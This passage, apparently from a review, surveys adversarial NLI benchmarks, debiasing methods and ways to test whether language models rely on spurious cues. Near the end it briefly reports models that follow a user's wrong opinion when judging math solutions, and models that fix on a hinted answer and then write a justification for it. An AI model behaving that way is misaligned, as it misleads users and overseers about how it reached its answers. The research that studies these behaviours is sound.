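The evaluation did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and of those tested, only Grok reasoned before answering, so 77.9% is not the limit of what current models can do. ANLI still separates models that score similarly on MNLI. The two OLMo models, for example, differ by half a point on MNLI and ten points on ANLI.

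Grok did better on ANLI than on MNLI, though on only 400 items per task. Items that fooled BERT and RoBERTa in 2019 are evidently not harder for every later model. MNLI's labels may also lower Grok's score. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama 3.1 model had been marked wrong and found that all of them left some room for interpretation.

### The dispute over selecting items that models fail

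Nie and colleagues present their method as a remedy for fixed benchmarks, which eventually stop separating good models from better ones. In each new round, people write items intended to fool the latest model, which produces a harder test. If models have learned a spurious pattern, people will find items where the pattern fails, and those items can then be used as training data.

"Adversarial NLI: A New Benchmark for Natural Language Understanding" reports that adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data left its MNLI accuracy unchanged and raised its score on the numerical reasoning stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%. The higher score is weaker evidence of numerical reasoning than it seems, because simple rules that ignore the numbers do about as well on that test.

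Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard benchmarks are failing but reject building tests from a model's failures as the remedy. Their main objection is that a test should cover everything the task requires. Keeping only the examples a model gets wrong removes those that test what it already does well, so a later model could lose one of those abilities without scoring lower. Any model that makes errors would also score very poorly on a test made only of those errors.

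They also argue that a test made from one model's errors rewards other models for being different rather than better. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong and share only 20 of these errors. Both are 90% accurate. On a test made from A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. On a test made from B's errors, the scores are reversed.

The real datasets show a milder version of this. Bartolo and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa each scored lower than the other on the questions written against it. On ANLI's third round, written against RoBERTa, a BERT model trained on all three rounds scored 46.1% and RoBERTa 44.4%, although RoBERTa was about five points better on MNLI.

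Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection on a larger scale. They used 18 models in turn to filter the evaluation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items and removed the items that most of these classifiers got right. They then scored all 18 models, using separately trained copies, on the remaining items.

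Filtering with stronger models generally made the sets harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. When a model and the filter were based on the same pretrained model, the model nearly always fell several places and never rose. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, because scores on the filtered NLI sets are so close that a few items can change a model's rank, but noise would not lower models' ranks so consistently on their own filtered sets.

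Stronger filters also left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed. These items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and plain accuracy does not distinguish between them.

These results come from filtering existing items, so they apply less directly to ANLI, where writers could invent new items and other people confirmed the labels. Phang and colleagues did find that ANLI and the questions from Bartolo and colleagues were hardest for the models used to collect them, but they call this evidence limited because it covers only two such models. They advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the performance of the model used to select its items.

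Bowman and Dahl think adversarial work could be useful in competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each system. Nie and colleagues' error rates are close to such a measure. Their rate on Wikipedia passages, which fell from 18.3% to 6.9%, takes into account both failed and successful attempts to fool the model, while a score on the surviving items leaves out the failed ones.

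## Changing the data or the training to test a diagnosis

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a suspected cue by making the cue useless during training and checking whether the model changes as predicted. If BERT answers "entailment" because of word overlap, training it so that overlap doesn't help predict the label should raise its accuracy on items where overlap suggests the wrong answer and lower it somewhat where overlap suggests the right one. A general improvement in reading comprehension would raise accuracy on both. Researchers developed most of these methods, known as debiasing, to improve models, but a method that works also provides evidence about what was wrong with the original model.

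Most repairs discard training items or reduce their influence, which changes a model's accuracy whether or not the diagnosis is right. A fair test therefore compares the repaired model with one trained after removing the same amount of data at random.

### Balancing or deleting items

In an invented example, 100 training hypotheses contain "no", of which 70 are labeled contradiction, 18 neutral and 12 entailment. A researcher can balance the cue by keeping 12 with each label and discarding the other 64. The word then carries no information about the label.

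Deleting the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right would instead remove the 70 contradictions and keep the other 30 items. "No" would then be a perfect sign that an item is not a contradiction, the same problem Gururangan and colleagues saw in the Hard subset.

*HypoNLI* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. It collects cue phrases, which are words and short phrases that occur with one label in more than a given share of cases, then deletes every training item that contains one, whatever the item's label. As a control, it instead deletes the same number of training items at random. The table shows the accuracy of ESIM on SNLI. Test items are "easy" if all their cue phrases point to the right label and "hard" if they all point to a wrong one.

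| Training data | Share of SNLI kept | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Random deletion | 67% | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| Phrases above 80% deleted | 67% | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| Random deletion | 20% | 83.6 | 96.6 | 62.2 |
| Phrases above 60% deleted | 20% | 78.6 | 79.4 | 63.6 |

Compared with random deletion, removing the cue phrases lowered accuracy on easy items and raised it on hard ones, as the diagnosis predicts. The gains are small, since three points is only about ten of the 327 hard items. The losses on easy items are much larger, but they have a second possible cause. In SNLI, "no" passes the 80% threshold, so the retrained ESIM had never seen the word in a hypothesis, and some of its new errors may come from unfamiliar words. Balancing would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the word in the data.

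Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset until no correlations remain would also remove knowledge that readers need. Schlegel and colleagues point out that balancing the test set instead creates a distribution shift.

### Filtering without a list of cues

AFLite is an algorithm that deletes predictable items without anyone naming a cue. According to Schlegel and colleagues, it rests on the assumption that an item is suspect if its label follows linearly from its embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents the text. It works as follows:

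1. Compute an embedding for every item with a pretrained language model.
2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each item a score, which is the share of correct predictions among the rounds in which it was held out.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per pass, as long as their scores exceed a threshold.
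5. Repeat with the remaining items until too few exceed the threshold.

An item that was held out 20 times and predicted correctly 18 times has a score of 0.9, so it is a candidate for deletion if the threshold is 0.75. Repeating the passes gives some protection against the problem with "no". If one pass leaves the word as a sign against contradiction, the remaining items become more predictable, and the next pass can delete some of them.

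AFLite is a weak test of a particular diagnosis because it doesn't show which cue made an item predictable. A linear classifier can also succeed on an item that is simply easy. Phang and colleagues used AFLite to filter test sets and found that the choice of filter changes the ranking of models, a finding that applies here too. To test a diagnosis with AFLite, a researcher would have to measure a specific cue before and after filtering, then check whether a model trained on the filtered data relies less on that cue.

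### Training on edited items

Researchers can also add items that pair the cue with a different label, instead of deleting items. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers make the smallest edits to SNLI items that would change the correct label. A model then trains on both versions. Most of an item's words now appear under two labels, so they are much less useful for predicting the label, while the words that changed it remain useful.

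Schlegel and colleagues report that such edited data make models more robust outside the training distribution. But adding edited items also makes the training set larger, which alone could help. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) controlled for size in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Models trained on the edited data generalized no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and did worse on some challenge items. One likely reason is that an edited item repeats most of its original, so edited items contain less variety than the same number of new ones.

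The cues could still be a problem despite this negative result. Workers may have kept making the same few kinds of edit, which would teach a model little beyond those edits. The result shows that a plausible fix can fail even when the diagnosis behind it is well supported.

In December 2025, Román Jaimes used language models to do the editing. He started with the 20 word pairs most predictive of a label, such as "nobody is". For items containing one of these pairs, GPT-5 mini rewrote the premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to approve the result. Among validation items whose hypothesis contained "nobody is", the share labeled contradiction fell from 100% to 50%.

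| Training of ELECTRA-Small | SNLI | Both items of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Then on the pairs alone | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Then on the pairs, mixed with as many random SNLI items | 88.4 | 81.0 |

A model that ignores the premise cannot get both items in a pair right, because they share a hypothesis but have different labels. The rise from 63.5% to 81.0% therefore suggests that the retrained model uses the premise more. However, the same pipeline produced the training and test pairs, and it introduces its own cue. It changes entailment to contradiction, contradiction to entailment, and neutral to either one, so no edited premise has the label "neutral". A model that recognizes GPT-5 mini's style could rule out one of the three labels. Srikanth and Rudinger's 300 SNLI items would be a fairer test, because people rewrote those premises and some of the new labels are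 neutral.

### Training against a cue-only model

Researchers can also leave the data alone and change how much a model learns from each item. They first train a cue-only model on just the suspected cue, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They then train the main model so that it learns little from items the cue-only model already gets right.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently proposed product-of-experts training. During training, it multiplies the main model's probabilities *p* by the cue-only model's probabilities *b*, label by label, and rescales the result to add up to 1:

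*p̂* ∝ *p* × *b*

Training reduces the loss, a measure of error equal to −ln *p̂* for the correct label. Suppose the main model gives the three labels probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the cue-only model gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, which rescale to about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04). If the first label is correct, the loss is 0.12, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. The combined prediction is already nearly right, so the main model learns little from this item. If the second label is correct, the loss rises from 1.20 to 2.71, and the main model learns more from the item than usual. After training, the cue-only model is discarded and only the main model is used to make predictions.

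Multiplying the two models' probabilities is strictly correct only if, among items with the same label, the cue is unrelated to everything else in the item. Clark and colleagues think this assumption is often too strong. In one variant, the main model learns how much weight to give the cue-only model's probabilities *b* for each item by raising them to a power *g*. The main model could learn to set *g* to zero and use the cue again, so a second variant adds a penalty to discourage this.

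Reweighting is simpler. Clark and colleagues multiply each item's loss by 1 − *b* for the correct label, which is 0.2 in the example. Debiased focal loss, a related method, uses (1 − *b*)^γ instead, so the weight falls to 0.04 when γ = 2.

Confidence regularization, from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), lowers the model's confidence on items with cues without changing those items' weight in training. The method first trains an ordinary model, the teacher, then trains the main model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels alone. It flattens the teacher's probabilities when the cue-only model gives the correct label a high probability β, by raising each one to the power 1 − β and rescaling. If the teacher gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.8, the main model's target becomes about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26), so it still learns to favor the first label,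 but with less confidence.

### A check with a planted cue

With real data, nobody knows how much a cue contributes to a score, so Clark and colleagues added a cue of their own. They put a "0", "1" or "2" in front of every MNLI hypothesis, so that the digit matched the label 80% of the time, and trained a network similar to ESIM. They tested it on items with the same cue and on items with random digits.

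| Training | Digit matches the label 80% of the time | Random digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 69.4 |
| Reweighting | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary, with random digits in training too | – | 78.9 |

The last row gives the network's accuracy when there was no cue to learn. The planted cue raised accuracy by 7.6 points where it predicted the label and lowered it by 9.5 where it did not. Product-of-experts training recovered about 70% of the loss. The remaining five-point gap between the two columns means that the network still used the digit to some extent, even though the training targeted exactly that cue.

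Another planted cue shows how a repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. In this dataset, each digit stood for one of the three labels, and the digit in an example almost never matched the correct label, so it ruled out one label without distinguishing between the other two. The cue-only model therefore gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every item. This made the weights almost equal, and reweighting raised accuracy on test items with random digits only from 68.1% to 70.4%. Product-of-experts training reached 77.3%, so a researcher who had tried only reweighting might have wrongly dismissed the diagnosis.

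In the other dataset, a second token at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the digit was reliable. The cue-only model wasn't given that token, but the main model was, and the main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model's mistakes. Where the digit was random, the main model gave the label indicated by the digit an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it a third. Product-of-experts training had turned the digit into a cue against that label, much as deletion can with "no". The variant with a learned power avoided this, averaging 34.5%.

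### Gains that depend on knowing the test

On real data, the usual test is HANS. Clark and colleagues trained a cue-only model on several measures of word overlap, then used it while training BERT on MNLI to discourage BERT from relying on the same cues. BERT's HANS score rose from 62.4% to 67.9% with product-of-experts training and to 69.2% with reweighting, while its MNLI accuracy fell by about one point or less. These gains support the diagnosis that BERT relies on word overlap, though scores varied considerably between runs, as they did among McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT.

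For reading comprehension, they tested whether BiDAF picks the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question. The next table gives F1 scores for an updated BiDAF on Jia and Liang's AddSent items and on ordinary SQuAD.

| Training | Cue-only model matches on | AddSent | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | All words | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Product of experts | All but pronouns and numbers | 47.2 | 78.6 |
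| Learned power with penalty | All words | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| Learned power with penalty | All but pronouns and numbers | 51.8 | 75.9 |

This experiment gives only modest evidence that word matching is a large part of how BiDAF answers, though it may well be. The nine-point gain in the last row comes partly from knowledge of the test. Clark and colleagues left out pronouns and numbers because AddSent's misleading sentences never repeat those from the question. They also chose the strength of the penalty by its results on the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. The version with neither advantage gained 1.9 points.

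The drop on ordinary SQuAD is also an unreliable measure of how much the cue had inflated the score. Clark and colleagues note that their methods reduce the effective amount of training data, because the main model learns little from any item the cue-only model can answer. That could lower the ordinary score even if the cue had never helped.

### Recent results on NLI

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026) reports that debiasing ELECTRA-Small reduced its agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%, and interprets the drop as less reliance on artifacts. Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%.

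These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Despite its name, the method reweights items, giving each one less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is in any label, right or wrong. Items whose cues make that model confident in the wrong label therefore lose weight too, although the main model would learn the most from them. The published weights also don't match the formula. An item with a confidence of 0.38 should have 3.7 times the weight of one with 0.91, but the paper gives it ten times the weight.

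Agreement is also hard to interpret, because two accurate models often agree without sharing any cues. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 54% of the items at the first accuracy and 44% at the second. Debiasing therefore removed most of the excess agreement if the accuracy was 45.8%, but if it was 57.7%, there was no excess even before debiasing. The comparison of different debiasing strengths doesn't help resolve this, since the paper describes it as simulated.

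Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, give better evidence, with five runs per method. They first train a very small BERT and call the items it gets wrong the minority, on the assumption that a small model learns mostly cues. While the main model trains, they blend the internal representation of every other item with that of a random minority item with the same label:

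*z* = (1 − λ) × (majority item) + λ × (minority item)

They draw λ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the original item always makes up at least half of the blend. Blending weakens the cue but keeps the label. The table compares this method with others, all applied to BERT trained on MNLI. The last column shows accuracy on the NLI stress tests by Naik and colleagues.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
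|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 71.9 | 62.5 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 |

Product-of-experts training and confidence regularization raised the HANS score by 7 to 10 points but did not improve stress-test scores. The HANS gains are therefore consistent with a correction for one cue and unlikely to reflect a general improvement in reading. Interpolated learning improved both scores, which makes it the better correction on these figures. However, it is a less specific test of a diagnosis because it does not target a named cue, and its gains could come from weakening several cues at once.

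Another result in the paper is a reason for caution. When Korakakis and colleagues mislabeled 5% of the training data, a model trained the ordinary way reached only 41.8% accuracy on MNLI, less than half the usual figure. Mislabeling 5% of the data should not lower accuracy that much, which suggests a problem with at least that experiment.

### Changing the architecture

Some repairs change the structure of the model. If a model makes errors about who did what to whom, starting from a grammatical analysis should reduce them. Schlegel and colleagues write that models built on syntax trees tend to be less prone to syntactic biases, citing the original HANS study, but that study offers little support for the claim. SPINN, which uses a syntax tree, did only a little better than ESIM on examples where the heuristics fail, and BERT, which has no tree, beat SPINN on two of the three heuristics.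 The models also differ in many other ways, so even a large gap would be hard to attribute to the trees.

Adding a component to the model can make the test more specific. InferSent turns each sentence into a separate vector, so researchers can try to remove label information from the hypothesis vector alone. *HypoNLI* attaches a second classifier that tries to predict the label from that vector, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail. This adversarial training alone raised accuracy on SNLI's hard items only slightly, from 58.9% to 59.9%. Also giving extra weight to the items that matter most for each part of the network raised it to 67.3%, but accuracy on easy items fell from 97.2% to 78.2%.

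Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the loss is more than twice the gain. The hypothesis vector has to contain the meaning of the hypothesis, and some meanings legitimately make a label more likely. Training the encoder to remove all information that predicts the label probably removes some of this meaning too.

### Whether the cue leaves the model

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that debiased models that do better on HANS still represent word overlap in most cases. They trained BERT with several debiasing methods, took its internal vector for each sentence pair, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the vector whether the pair has a given cue. A pair has the word-overlap cue if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

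They measured how easily the probe could do this by compression:

*C* = (bits needed to transmit the answers without the vectors) / (bits needed with them)

Suppose half of 1,000 pairs contain the cue. Recording whether each pair contains it takes 1,000 bits without the probe. If the probe reduces this to 250 bits, *C* is 1,000/250 = 4. A higher *C* means the cue is easier to extract. The table shows some of their results for word overlap in MNLI, averaged over five runs, next to accuracy on the HANS items where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

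| BERT | Compression | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Every debiasing method made overlap easier to extract than ordinary training did, and strengthening the debiasing by raising γ in the focal loss made it easier still. In six of seven comparisons across three datasets and three cues, models that had improved more on difficult test sets tended to have higher compression. Each comparison covers only six to eight models, and there are exceptions, as on SNLI, where two methods improved the HANS score while lowering compression. Korakakis and colleagues later found higher compression for most earlier methods too, but interpolated learning had about the same compression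 as ordinary training.

The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a model has to detect pairs with high overlap to treat them more carefully, and a vector that marks them clearly would help. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad.

A probe's success is poor evidence that a model relies on a cue, because the debiased models depended on overlap less but encoded it more clearly. The repair changed how the models' answers depend on the cue without removing the information, so further training on data that reward using the cue might bring the old behavior back.

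The table is also incomplete evidence of reduced reliance because it leaves out the entailed HANS items. Results on those items would show whether a repair had made the model answer "non-entailment" too often.

### When the model cannot be retrained

Users of a commercial chatbot can't change its training data or its weights, but they can change the cue in the input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of an item for each possible value of the cue and average the model's predictions:

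*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ × *M*(*x* with the cue set to *s*)

*M* is the probability the model gives to one of two answers, and the weights *w*ₛ sum to 1. Because the average covers every value, it doesn't depend on which value the original item had.

Suppose a biography's content makes it 62% likely that the person is an attorney rather than a paralegal, and that 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Under the paper's assumptions, the model gives a 97% probability of attorney if the text describes a man and 8% if it describes a woman. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 52%, which is correctly above one half but too close to it. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights ranks items as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue, although the probabilities are inaccurate.

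They tested the method on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion, which was usually wrong in the test data. Without training on the task, the models had an average AUC of 0.11, where guessing gives 0.5, so they mostly followed the user. Averaging over three versions, in which the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect or is unsure, raised the AUC to 0.61. For occupations, where the untrained models relied less on gender, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

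The difference between a model's answers to two versions of an item measures how much the model relies on the cue, so the procedure can detect that reliance as well as correct for it. The cue must be known, and an editor must be able to change it without changing the correct answer. An opinion at the end of a prompt meets that condition, as does the order of answer options, which other researchers have handled by averaging over permutations. Matton and colleagues did not test NLI, where the best-known cue is negation in the hypothesis. Removing "no" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label, so the average would mix answers to two different questions.

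## Combining methods to show that a model relies on a cue

A hypothesis-only baseline can show that a dataset contains cues, but not that a full-input model uses them. To show that a particular model relies on a particular cue, researchers have to connect several kinds of evidence:

1. Train a classifier on part of each item, to find out whether that part predicts the answer.
2. Use word counts or other statistics to name a candidate cue, and confirm on separate data that it predicts the answer.
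3. Edit items so that the cue disappears but the correct answer stays the same.
4. Run the same model, without retraining it, on the original and edited items.

The last two steps are necessary because a model may ignore a pattern that predicts the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, which studies a task other than reading comprehension or natural language inference. They trained a small language model to predict whether an immune receptor binds to a protein fragment, using text from five analysis programs. The model reached an AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. Using a simple text classifier, they then found that one program's output predicted binding through the code number of a protein structure, which happened to appear in a file name.

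The classifier's finding did not show that the language model used the code numbers, so Liu and colleagues blanked them out, and the model's AUC fell to 0.50. When they blanked out the protein fragments instead, as a control, the AUC stayed at 0.82. If removing the code numbers had also changed nothing, the classifier would have found a pattern in the data that the model did not use. The classifier found the pattern only when it read each program's output separately. It scored 0.49 on all five outputs joined together, so a weak baseline can miss a strong cue in one part of a long input.

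### UNMASK: from candidate cues to edited items

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search for cues and the edits. GPT-4o is first given MNLI training pairs without their labels and generates surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains one of these 21 negation words". It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. From 5,000 pairs it generated 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

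UNMASK then tests each pattern against each label on 70% of the pairs and repeats the test on the other 30%. A pattern has to raise the odds of a label by a factor of at least 1.5 both times. For the negation words the factor was 2.86: about 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 28% of the pairs without one. (The paper's introduction gives the same figure for "never" alone, but its detailed results give it for the whole list.)

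Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa on the ten best-scoring patterns. They first looked at pairs where a pattern is present but its associated label is wrong. For all ten patterns, both models gave that label more often on these pairs than when the pattern was absent. Something other than the pattern could still have caused this, so they had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. They used the code to confirm that the pattern was gone, and had a different language model, Qwen3-32B, label each new pair without seeing the intended label.

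A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Pairs with the pattern that have the label | Edited pairs | Change in BERT's probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
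|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 39% | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 54% | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 60% | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 53% | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 72% | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
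| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 83% | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, but the last row, which they cite as evidence, is poor support for this. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation words did, and the test failed to detect an effect mainly because it had only 27 pairs. They estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

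The fifth row is better evidence because both models received the same 78 edited pairs, and BERT's probability fell while RoBERTa's barely changed. RoBERTa's results on two other contradiction patterns were also not statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.10 and 0.17, so the paper's claim that it is "immune" to all three patterns is a little strong.

### What else an edit changes

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because an edit changes more than the cue. The pattern that predicts its label worst produces the largest drop in the table. Rewriting an entailed hypothesis in words that the premise doesn't contain makes the entailment harder to recognize, and even a careful reader might become less sure. The pairs also came from the data used to train BERT and RoBERTa, so if a model had partly memorized a pair, any rewording could lower its confidence.

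Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that 45 clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model that reads correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 60 points on those edits, the average would fall by 6 points without any reliance on the cue. That is close to the effects in the last three rows. This explanation is unlikely for the fifth row, because RoBERTa did not react, but it could explain much of the effect of negation words, to which both models reacted.

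Another difficulty is that an edit can remove the listed words but leave a negation. In one published example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows this style. GPT-4o changed it to say that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". "Cannot" is still a negation, so the result concerns the listed words rather than negation in general.

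This edit also removed four patterns at once, as UNMASK does by default when several occur in the same pair. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on each pattern's effect. Three of the nine patterns that BERT uses are versions of word overlap, so the nine are not all separate shortcuts.

A second edit that changes about as many words but leaves the cue in place would control for all these problems. Ravuru and Srivastava instead applied UNMASK to film reviews as a control, where words such as "excellent" legitimately predict the label. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect, and the average change was under 1 point. They conclude that the test correctly rejects words that belong to the task. But the edit has to keep the sentiment unchanged, and a review usually contains other words with the same sentiment. A classifier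 that relied entirely on individual sentiment words could therefore produce the same result.

UNMASK's patterns were also somewhat useful for debiasing. Product-of-experts training on these patterns raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, and the same training on the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information raised it to 60.5%. The 60.5% figure comes from a single run, and the difference between the two results is smaller than the usual variation between runs. UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most cues of topic and style.

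### Influential training items and word attributions

Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's training. An influence function estimates how a model's answer to a test item would change if a particular training item had been missing:

influence(*z*, *x*) = ∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training item, *x* is the test item, and *L* is the loss, calculated for *x* with the answer the model actually gave. ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means removing *z* would make the model less confident in its answer to *x*.

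The influence-function formula is exact only for models much simpler than BERT, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) checked it by retraining in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, then retrained it without the tenth of the data that had the most positive influence on a test item. BERT's confidence in its answer fell by 11.6 points on average, whereas deleting a random tenth changed it by 0.1 points.

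Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) reasoned that if BERT relies on word overlap, the training items that most influence its answer, for or against, should have high overlap. One HANS item pairs "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager". Among the training items that most supported BERT's answer was the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", which has nothing to do with active and passive sentences, but both phrases contain "price" and "caps".

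Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the influence and overlap of the training items to measure how concentrated overlap is among the most influential ones. A larger coefficient means that it is more concentrated. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for 30 HANS items and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI items, and they conclude that BERT relies less on overlap when processing ordinary text.

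A simpler explanation is that training items may be influential because they resemble the test item, since every HANS item has complete overlap. The coefficient was practically the same whether BERT answered "entailment" (0.00328) or "non-entailment" (0.00330), which fits resemblance at least as well as a rule that overlap means entailment. Han and colleagues say that a cue's presence in the most influential items is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. The method is also slow. One test item took about ten minutes with 10,000 training items, so all of MNLI would take over six hours per test item at that rate.

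Word attributions are much faster to compute than influence functions. They score each word of an item by how much it supports the model's answer, for example by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding by the embedding itself. They suit cues that consist of one word, such as "nobody", but not overlap, which is a relation between two sentences. Han and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for film reviews, where training items that contained the test item's most supportive word tended to have more influence. For NLI, such training items tended to have less influence.

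*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* joins the two methods by retrieving influential training items and highlighting the words in them that mattered most. On 1,000 HANS items, this was fair to good at highlighting the words that the two sentences share. But the makers of HANS built it around overlap, so the experiment shows that the combination can confirm a suspected cue, not that it can discover a new one.

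### Looking for shortcuts that nobody has guessed

Lee and colleagues propose looking for unknown shortcuts inside a model, and hope this would also make it possible to measure how much the model uses them and to remove them. They have not yet run an experiment on NLI, and they explain why the idea is difficult. In an invented example, all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men and all the men are doctors. A unit inside the model that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and inspecting it on similar data cannot show which of the two it represents.

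The same problem would arise in SNLI. A unit that is active for "Nobody is outside" might represent the word "nobody", negation in general, or a conflict with the premise. To tell these apart, researchers need items in which they occur separately, and those are the edited items that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Internal methods could still help researchers decide what to edit. Lee and colleagues rate four families of internal methods by whether their claims can be refuted, reproduced and used for prediction, and none fully meets all three standards.

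Models that write out their reasoning offer another signal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, suggest that a model taking a shortcut settles on its answer early and then writes a justification for it. They cut the reasoning off after each step and measure how widely the model's probabilities are spread at the point where it would give its answer:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

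If one answer has 95% of the probability and another has 5%, *H* is about 0.29 bits. If three answers are equally likely, *H* is about 1.58 bits. A low *H* near the start of the reasoning counts as a sign of a shortcut.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues created known shortcuts by intervention. They added the correct answer to a math or programming problem as a hint, and called a response a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For a small model, early commitment separated shortcuts from genuine solutions with an AUC of 0.78 in math and 0.64 in programming when the hint was openly stated. The AUCs were 0.87 and 0.77 when the model had learned in training to exploit a hint that was not pointed out in the prompt. In math, the method also did better than GPT-4o judging the written reasoning, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.64 for open hints and 0.90 against 0.62 for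 hints that were not pointed out.

These results may not carry over to NLI. The math problems were deliberately hard, so an early answer was suspicious. An NLI item can be as easy as recognizing that a soccer game is a sport, so a model that produces "entailment" immediately may not be relying on a cue. Early answers could help researchers choose which items to edit, but they would still have to compare the model's answers with and without the cue.

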